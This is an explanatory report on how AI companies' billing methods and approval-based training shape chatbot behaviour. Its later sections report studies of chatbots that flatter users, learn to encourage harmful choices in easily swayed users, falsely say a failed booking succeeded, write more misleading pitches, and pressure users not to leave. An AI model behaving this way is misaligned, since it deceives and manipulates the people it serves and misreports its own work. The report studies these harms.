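Google's result depends on viewers punishing a platform that shows too many advertisements, which Facebook users hardly do. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 per cent of its users free of advertisements without telling them. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, including Meta staff, found that people who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than those who didn't. In 2022 the researchers also asked 53,166 users in 13 countries how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month, with real payments at stake. The typical answer was $31.04 from people with advertisements and $31.95 from people without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey could not have detected a difference much smaller than $3.

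In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without Meta's involvement. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for six weeks. The extension then hid most advertisements for some participants, and for others it replaced each advertisement with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Each group had its own control group.

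| Change | Time spent on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 82% fewer advertisements | 6% more over six weeks |
| Same number, chosen for other people | 13% less in the long run |

Hiding the advertisements made little difference even after nineteen weeks. Neither change affected how much money people wanted to give up Facebook. The result in the second row suggests that well-matched advertisements help keep people on the site, which fits the search experiment at the start of this section.

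Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of time with respect to advertising is below 0.1, which means that 10 per cent more advertisements would reduce the time people spend on Facebook by less than 1 per cent. If advertising prices stayed the same, revenue would rise by about 9 per cent (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089). In their model, the most profitable policy is to show the most advertisements to the people who mind them least. Facebook's behaviour is consistent with that. Advertisements made up about 13 per cent of the average feed, but two-thirds of the variation in that share came from lasting differences between people, and age was the best predictor.

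Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then simulated a Facebook funded by subscriptions. Users reacted far more to a fee than to ads. The advertising version earned at least as much profit and left users better off, because a fee would have driven many of them away. When users could choose either version, about 17 per cent chose to pay, and the totals hardly changed. They conclude that the dominance of advertising doesn't appear to come from exploiting consumers.

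Nobody in the experiment paid a subscription, so that comparison depends on the model. The participants were also desktop users who had joined by clicking on a Facebook advertisement, and they may mind advertisements less than most people do. The larger limitation is that the simulation holds the quality of what Facebook shows constant, which leaves out the main objection of critics of advertising-funded platforms, that pursuing users' time changes the posts they see. The comparison is good evidence that advertisements themselves do viewers little harm, but it does not measure any harm from what a platform does to keep them there.

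### New targets under the same bill

Two platforms changed what their software was designed to maximise without changing how advertisers paid, and the people who made videos and posts on them adapted quickly.

Until 2012 YouTube recommended videos largely by their number of views, and a view began with a click. Suppose YouTube offers two videos to a thousand people each. One has a misleading title and gets 100 clicks, but viewers leave after 20 seconds, so people watch it for 33 minutes in all. The other has an honest title and gets 40 clicks, but viewers stay for five minutes, for a total of 200 minutes. Ranking by views favours the misleading video, while ranking by watch time, the total time people spend watching, favours the honest one. YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, and Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of its recommendations, later wrote that views immediately fell by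 20 per cent. The company accepted the loss, set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in 2016.

Watch time is harder to fake than a click, but people can watch for a long time and regret it. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. Sigerson and colleagues report that after three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking. YouTube has since added surveys on whether viewers found a video worth their time.

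Such reversals are unusual. The platform staff whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted agreed that a change that looks good in a short test normally still looks good later. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. The staff expect short tests to mislead in only a few areas, including content quality, where viewers' interests are most at stake.

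In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends, over content that people watched passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Advertisers kept paying for impressions and clicks, and Facebook's revenue rose by 37 per cent that year. OpenAI has since promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it.

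In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published details from internal Facebook documents. The new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction such as an angry face, and thirty for a substantial comment, and people comment a lot when they are furious. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them to post more negatively, and Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and abuse were unusually common among reshared posts. Facebook replied that the change was based on research about what was good for people and that online anger had many other causes. It later reduced the weight of some signals. The company also began to tie staff bonuses partly to progress on social problems. The documents contain complaints and correlations, and Facebook published no experiment separating the formula's effect from that of the politics of those years.

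Facebook tested the opposite kind of change by switching off some of the rules that pushed down low-quality posts, chiefly those against clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active, and impressions were up by about 0.4 per cent, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company concerned with long-term revenue would therefore have kept the rules, just as Google cut its mobile advertising. That reasoning protects viewers only from things that eventually drive them away. If some posts lead a person to argue with strangers on Facebook every night, the extra use would count in favour of those posts, even in a two-year test.

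## How AI developers and deployers are paid in 2026

AI companies bill in more ways than Facebook does, and extra use is worth more to them under some billing methods than others. In 2026 developers and deployers charge by the token, by subscription, for advertising or for each completed task, and many combine several of these. Tokens are the chunks of text that language models read and write, each usually a short word or part of a longer one.

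| Way of charging | What raises income | Who loses when the result is bad | What the metric leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | More requests and longer answers | Customer | Whether the answer was right |
| Subscription | More subscribers who stay longer, and cheaper answers | Customer, until they cancel | What people use the product for |
| Advertising | More showings or clicks | Advertiser if nobody buys, user if the answer is poor | The quality of the answer above the advertisement |
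| Per completed task | More tasks that count as complete | Seller, if someone notices the failure | Failures that nobody reports |

### Tokens and subscriptions

Paying by the token is like paying by the impression, because the customer pays whether or not the output is useful. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million output tokens, and a software company sends the developer's model a million questions a month. At 700 tokens an answer, the monthly bill is $7,000. If the answers become 50% longer, the bill rises to $10,500, even if the extra text only repeats what came before. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that paying by the token gives an AI agent designed to make money a reason to be wordy.

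A customer who buys a million answers will probably notice the bill, though, and can try another model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen accept that per-token payment may last if developers compete mainly on performance. They worry more about a market with a few dominant sellers, where only the largest customers could negotiate better terms.

A flat subscription instead gives the developer a reason to provide shorter, cheaper and worse answers, because each extra answer costs it money and brings in no more revenue that month. The user may not be able to tell, because a chatbot can pass a question to a weaker model without showing that it has.

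As evidence, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which got worse at complex engineering work after Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and set the default level of effort to medium. They think these changes helped the company and hurt its users. This evidence is weak, partly because the changes also made answers faster, which users want. The case also fits subscriptions better than token billing, since a developer that charged only by the token would lose revenue if its model thought less.

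The main check on a subscription business is that people can cancel. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents this as aligning the company's interests with its users', since people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them. OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came to do, and that it watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a better sign of value than minutes, but people may also come back because they are lonely or because the chatbot agrees with them too readily.

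### ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month plan. Six days later, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI To Charge Based On Ad View Impressions, Not Clicks* (2026) relayed a report that it would bill advertisers by impressions rather than clicks. The test began on 9 February at $60 per thousand impressions, and advertisers had to commit at least $200,000. Within ten weeks the price had fallen to as little as $25 in some cases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. StackAdapt, an advertising technology firm, was offering selected buyers a price of $15 per thousand.

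In April some advertisers could bid $3 to $5 for a click instead of paying for showings. On 5 May OpenAI announced click pricing and began opening its ad-buying system to businesses of all sizes. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) justifies click pricing on the grounds that people often use ChatGPT to compare options and make decisions, so a click can show that an advertisement was relevant. Click pricing made OpenAI's income depend on how many people clicked. At $4 a click, OpenAI needs clicks on 1.5 per cent of showings to earn the $60 per thousand it first charged, but only about 0.6 per cent to match $25 per thousand.

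The auction resembles Google's. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, it weights bids by relevance and sets the price from the next bid down.

To aim advertisements at likely buyers, OpenAI needed advertisers to tell it who had bought something, so it released tracking code for their websites. Advertisers who wanted early access to conversion-optimised campaigns had to set up at least one type of conversion by 1 June. Those campaigns began on 5 June, according to the schedule in PPC Land (2026). AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI had released them more widely, still charging for each click. OpenAI introduced this combination four months after advertising began in ChatGPT, while Google introduced it in 2007, 13 years after web advertising began.

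In August OpenAI next started to show advertisers how many sales came within a day of someone seeing an advertisement without clicking on it. It reported these sales in a separate column and didn't use them for bidding or billing, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*. By late October advertisers could choose to pay by the impression while OpenAI's system pursued sales that followed either a view or a click. OpenAI told them on its help page, "Selecting Clicks will lower your conversions." Neither option charges per conversion.

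In under nine months, OpenAI went from charging advertisers for impressions to charging for clicks, and then partly back to impressions, while its optimisation target moved steadily towards sales. It justifies the return to impressions by arguing that someone may see an advertisement while exploring an idea and come back to buy days later. That does happen, and click tracking would miss it. But sales that follow a view without a click are also the easiest to credit wrongly to an advertisement, because the buyer never responded to it. Some of the conversions that advertisers "lose" by choosing clicks may be sales they would have made anyway. Only a holdout test could show how many, and OpenAI's help page gives no figures.

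Advertisers carry the risk in either case. OpenAI's *Billing & Payment* says that getting fewer conversions than expected is not in itself grounds for a refund. At the end of August, OpenAI announced that its advertising business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, days after agencies had complained publicly of poor results (MediaPost, *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported in September that some advertisers paid $3 per click and others $22, and that OpenAI had published no benchmarks that would explain the gap.

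### The pledge not to optimise for time spent

When OpenAI announced the advertisements, it also published principles for them in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI promises that advertisers will not influence answers or see conversations, and that there will always be a way to use ChatGPT without advertisements. It also says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

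Critics doubted the promise about time more than the others. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought OpenAI had a decent chance of keeping two of its promises in the short term, but that this one "looks harder to maintain". The software developer Reece (2026) wrote that a company that earns money from advertisements finds it hard not to optimise for more of them. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI on the day the advertisements began, warned that the company risked following Facebook's path. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) objected that users cannot check whether OpenAI has adjusted its answers to favour a product, and called for regular independent audits.

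OpenAI's defenders were mostly its own executives. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, argued that advertising widens access to ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that billions of people could not pay for subscriptions. In March OpenAI reported that its advertising test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. But OpenAI chose those measures, and a test of a few weeks would miss the slow changes in habit that Google found over three months. In an Ipsos survey, nearly two-thirds of American adults said advertisements would make them trust AI search results less, but surveys are a poor guide to what people do. Competitors may put more pressure on OpenAI than surveys do. Perplexity, an AI search company, dropped advertising over concerns about trust, and Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promising that its chatbot,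 Claude, would not carry advertisements.

How OpenAI sells advertisements gives the pledge some support. It said at the start that advertisements could not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics, so a long talk about a divorce earns it nothing directly. In conversion-optimised campaigns, the most valuable conversations are with people about to buy something, and these may be short.

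However, the pledge covers only time. Advertisements appear below answers, so more answers mean more places to put them. Somebody who asks ten quick questions gives OpenAI more places than somebody who spends an hour reading one long reply. OpenAI could keep its promise while trying to increase messages or return visits, and it has said that it tracks return visits. The conversation about the divorce might also bring the person back the next day to ask about shoes.

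### When a customer service case counts as resolved

Payment for completed tasks has spread furthest in customer service. Fin, called Intercom until March 2026, sells a chatbot of the same name that answers questions from other companies' customers, and charges for each case the chatbot resolves. The company claims to resolve more than two million cases a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (2026). Salesforce, the business software company that agreed to buy Fin in June, introduced similar pricing for its own chatbot in July. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, also charges by the resolved case.

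A business that buys one of these chatbots wants its customers' problems solved, but the seller can usually see only the conversation. All three companies therefore need a rule for customers who stop replying.

Fin charges 99 cents when a customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* calls the second case an "assumed resolution". A frustrated customer who leaves counts as one, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, which it does for free. Fin does not charge if it asked a question and the customer never replied, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for help. But a customer who asks for a human also counts as resolved, and the business pays, if the business has set Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying at that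 point.

Salesforce charges $2, and promised at launch that there would be no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Prasad Raje, its product chief for customer service, gave Martin a narrower definition in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A conversation of at least two turns counts as resolved if the customer neither asks for a human nor gives explicitly negative feedback before it times out. Under this definition, Salesforce still charges for customers who leave unhappy without saying so or asking for a human. Asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said, "we have no visibility into why or what they do next."

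Zendesk has a stricter test. If the customer sends nothing more for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the conversation dealt with the request. Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass, and since May 2026 it has classed those that fail as "contained". Its prices depend on the contract, but eesel AI's *Understanding Zendesk AI pricing*, a guide from a competitor, puts them at $1.50 for customers who commit in advance and $2 for the rest.

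| Seller | Price per resolved case | If the customer goes silent after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Counts as resolved, after 24 hours if the business uses another company's help desk software |
| Salesforce | $2 | Counts as resolved after two hours, or ten minutes on the phone |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 | Counts after 72 hours, if a language model agrees |

Under this rule, the seller can earn more from a worse chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop. The chatbot solves 600 of their problems, 250 people ask for a human, and 150 give up without saying so. Fin's seller would charge $742.50 for 750 cases, including $148.50 for the 150 failures. If the chatbot made it harder to reach a human and 100 of the 250 also gave up without saying so, the seller would earn another $99 without solving any more problems.

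Several things limit this. A shop can look up every conversation that Fin charged for, and it can tell Fin when to hand over to staff. Salesforce supplies transcripts if a business disputes a bill. A shop with angry customers may switch to another provider. But the shop has nothing like the sales records an advertiser can use to check a platform's count. Looking for repeat contacts and complaints will miss the people who gave up.

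Zendesk's test reduces the problem, and Zendesk earns less when its model is strict. In a marketing article from April, Zendesk criticised competitors for counting conversations such as one where a customer asks about a refund, is told that refunds take five to seven business days, and leaves. A model that reads the text can detect that the question wasn't answered, but not whether a refund the chatbot promised ever arrived. None of these rules can identify people who would have found the answer on the shop's website, which is again the problem of incremental effect.

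#### What the change does to risk

Salesforce's other prices for its chatbots include $2 per conversation and 10 cents for each action the chatbot takes, so the metrics can be compared. The table assumes 1,000 conversations with six actions each.

| Payment metric | Bill if 600 cases count as resolved | Bill if 300 do |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | $600 | $600 |
| Per conversation | $2,000 | $2,000 |
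| Per resolution | $1,200 | $600 |

Only the last method makes Salesforce lose money when its chatbot gets worse. It also protects the buyer from paying more for long conversations, since Salesforce doesn't charge extra for actions within a resolved case. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* attributes the spread of outcome-based pricing to companies' worries about token costs, and predicts haggling over definitions. Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems have also promoted versions of this pricing.

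A deployer that pays by the token and charges by the case has a reason to keep answers short. This incentive counters the wordiness that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, but the deployer can also shorten answers by leaving out information.

### Contracts for work that is harder to judge

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose outcome contracts for AI work in general, including work whose quality is expensive to check. They describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues in which an AI service chooses one of three OpenAI models to do a task, and the customer can't see which. The best model costs the service the most to run. The customer can judge the answer by its length, which is free to observe, because some models are more likely than others to write long answers. The customer can also pay to have a stronger model write its own answer and compare the two.

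Saig and colleagues calculated which contract would get the service to choose the best model at the lowest cost to the customer. It pays 3 cents for a long answer without checking it, and 47 cents for a short answer if a check finds it good. Checking only the short answers saves money. The customer did 14 per cent better than under the best simpler contract, which paid by length alone.

The calculation assumes that the service chooses the model but not the length of the answer. A real service could pad a bad short answer until it qualified for the 3 cents, which would bring back some of the wordiness the contract was meant to remove. The experiment shows that a well-designed contract can be worth having when the seller doesn't game the measure, but the history of click fraud and under-reported sales suggests that sellers will try. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about strong bonuses also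 applies.

#### Whose outcome the customer pays for

These schemes measure only outcomes for the paying customer. Amazon's guidance for companies that buy AI agents, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite with approval, suggests that a company hiring staff could pay one amount for each candidate screened and another for each person hired. A company selling an AI recruiter on those terms loses no revenue if the recruiter rejects good applicants because of their age, as long as it fills the jobs.

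If an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that no refund is due, and the passenger believes it and leaves, Fin's and Salesforce's rules would both count a resolution if the conversation was long enough. Zendesk's model might catch the error, but only if something in the text revealed it. The airline also keeps the money for the ticket, so it has little reason to look for the mistake, unlike an advertiser whose tracking has failed.

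The other payment schemes also ignore harm to users and third parties. A developer that charges by the token earns the same per token whether the customer is a fraudster or a charity, and a subscriber who grows dependent on a chatbot pays the same fee as one who doesn't. Advertisers pay for showings, clicks or the chance of a sale. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's contracts could in principle include a deduction for harm, since payment can depend on anything the customer can measure. But the customer writes the contract, and would include the deduction only if the harm also cost the customer money.

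## Whether rewarding use or approval makes AI products worse for users

The case for changing how AI companies earn money rests on three separate claims: that training a model on people's approval makes it behave worse towards them, that commercial pressure leads companies to train models that way, and that a different payment metric would stop them. Experiments support the claim about training fairly well. The evidence on commercial pressure is mostly journalism, and there is very little evidence on the payment metric.

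### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbots learn part of their manner through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. How much weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

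On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model handled fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept in check sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them whether or not they are right.

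Besides flattering people, OpenAI's updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model scored well on prepared sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions. The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same signal it had trained on. Such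 a test is unlikely to find fault with a model that has learned to get thumbs-ups.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to hold back a model because of its behaviour even when A/B test results looked good.

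OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal from the update, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. The update also can't have been the whole cause. The Star reported that Sam Altman had received puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

### Training on simulated approval

Researchers can isolate the effect of approval by using simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, over repeated rounds of new conversations with another model, which played the user and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users confided in a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give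 in. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with software that returned an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

The training produced harmful behaviour even when only 2 per cent of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. An invented example shows why. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users are independent-minded and 20 are easily swayed. An honest answer pleases 60 per cent of the independent users and 20 per cent of the others, while a flattering answer pleases 30 per cent of the independent users and 90 per cent of the others. The model therefore gets the most approval by flattering only the easily swayed users.

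| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-ups from the 980 | Thumbs-ups from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 588 | 4 | 592 |
| Flatters everyone | 294 | 18 | 312 |
| Flatters only the easily swayed | 588 | 18 | 606 |

Training on approval favours the last row, because nothing in the total offsets its small gain. A company that looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

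Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling instead of lying to them. The trained models often scored about as well as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

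Because the researchers wrote the simulated users so that harmful answers could earn approval, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. It does suggest that a model can learn during training to identify such people even when they are rare.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over an audience instead of pleasing one person. The models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, were again small. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model write more like the winning version. In the method shown here, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The middle column gives the trained model's share of wins against the untrained version, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The last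 column gives the share of the trained model's messages that a separate model judged misleading.

| Task and model | Share of wins after training | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
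| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One pitch invented a silicone watch case, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. But most of the increases were about one percentage point or less, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look clearer than it is, partly because it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

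El and Zou also showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). The simulated audience was therefore a fair guide to human preferences, at least in sales. The sales task resembles conversion-optimised bidding, because the model learns from what makes people want to buy. Even with a target closer to a sale, the pitches became slightly less honest.

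### What flattery does to the people who like it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 widely used models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done. The models endorsed the user's conduct 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. When given 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

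They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The half whose chatbot took their side came away 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends, than the other half. An earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that they also rated the answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

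The other half talked to a chatbot told to treat their conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of being told off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that set out several points of view. In one of its experiments, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, then chose which to carry on with. They chose the flattering one 54.6 per cent of the time, because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

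Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They reported slightly less satisfaction with real social contact than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers told participants to chat every other day, so the experiment can't show whether flattery would have brought them back unprompted.

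More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and randomly assigned people to one of the resulting versions. The tasks were discussing policy questions and getting feedback on emails. Naveed and Fain separately measured how often each version gave correct answers when a user kept pushing a wrong one.

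| Instructions | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Agree and validate, even against the facts | 8.7% |

A fourth version was mildly flattering but could still raise concerns gently. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly above the model with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated opinions about 72 per cent of the time on one test. Around 50 people used each version in each task, so the study could have missed a modest preference. If the pattern holds, a company could lose users' approval by making today's models less sycophantic and would gain little by making them more so.

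The harm also depends on the task. The versions didn't differ significantly in the quality of the finished emails or in how often people changed their opinions. A flattering chatbot may do more damage when the user is in a quarrel and the other side is absent.

Telling people about the flattery may not be enough to protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

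### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, all of which grow when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI model pose as a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. On the five commercial apps, 37 per cent of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure, while none did on the sixth, a wellness service.

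They then ran their own chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk with it for 15 minutes. When each person said goodbye, the chatbot gave either a polite farewell or one of five replies copied from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app |
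|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking for longer, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations they read, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Some people stayed out of politeness, and one offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

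Customers can't be relied on to punish manipulation. The last column rises with the others for crude tactics such as pleading, but not for the hint that there is one more thing to say. That hint kept people six times as long as a neutral farewell and didn't make them any more inclined to quit. A company that tracked both usage and cancellations would drop the pleading and keep the hint.

People in the second experiment were only imagining the app, and the experiment measured whether they intended to quit, not whether they did. Still, the results offer some support for OpenAI's view that holding people's attention is a poor way to keep them as users, at least when they can see what the chatbot is doing.

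### How far commercial pressure explains it

ChatGPT carried no advertisements until February 2026, so advertising income can't have caused its sycophancy in April 2025. Growth in use still mattered to OpenAI, because free users might subscribe later and because the company needed investors. According to the New York Times report, also carried by Khaleej Times, OpenAI was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and the billions it needed from investors for staff, chips and data centres.

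The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays its finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the spring model, but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that it decided to launch the model based on users' reactions, but it doesn't say that return visits were the deciding reaction.

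The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which one they preferred. Users liked early versions trained heavily in this way more, but those versions showed little improvement on tests of science or reasoning.

Competition adds to the pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, even if that delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI put off a new source of income to protect its lead with users. Altman didn't say exactly which improvements came first, so the memo is evidence of that motive but not of any particular kind of training.

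Developers may train on approval simply because ratings cost nothing to collect and are often informative. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A university or charity with a popular chatbot might well use the same data and have the same problems. Nobody has compared developers under strong commercial pressure with developers under little, so it is hard to say how much that pressure contributes.

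In its August 2025 post about its aims for ChatGPT, OpenAI also wrote that, often, "less time in the product is a sign it worked", giving the example of software that books a doctor's appointment without the user opening the app. It introduced reminders to take a break during long conversations and said it had changed how it used feedback. It published no figures showing that people who finish quickly are the ones who keep using the product. The Bing experiment described earlier is some evidence that they are, because people with worse search results gradually came back less often, though it concerns search and not conversation.

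OpenAI has also accepted some loss of usage. Kashmir Hill of the Times, quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, wrote that making the chatbot safer had meant "less usage". In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite protests from people who found its replacement cold, and whose objections had led OpenAI to keep the model once before. Fortune (2026) put the number still using it every day at about 100,000, or 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's daily users. So commercial pressure doesn't settle every decision, though giving up 0.1 per cent of users is a small concession.

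### Whether a different payment metric would help

None of these studies changed how a company earned its money and measured the effect on its product, but the companion apps allow a rough comparison. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and their chatbots used emotional pressure in 59, 57 and 13.5 per cent of farewells. The figures for Replika and Character.ai, which relied on subscriptions and other purchases, were 31 and 26.5 per cent. A comparison of five apps that differ in many other ways proves little, but it gives no sign that advertising is the deciding factor. The wellness app that never used pressure is run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes more than profit. That purpose, or the app's focus on mental health, may explain its record better than what it charges for.

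Subscriptions, advertisements and token charges all reward a company when people come back, which may be why switching between them would change so little. OpenAI changed its training and launch tests in 2025 without changing how it charged, just as YouTube moved from views to watch time without changing what advertisers paid for.

Unlike payment for use or approval, a harm charge would reduce a company's income when its product harmed users. Suppose a chatbot has a million subscribers at $20 a month, and a more flattering version would keep 91 per cent of them instead of 90. The 10,000 extra subscribers would bring in $200,000 a month. Suppose the flattering version would also raise the number of users in a serious crisis from 400 to 500 a month. The company would still prefer that version if it were charged $1,000 for each user in crisis, but would drop it once the charge passed $2,000.

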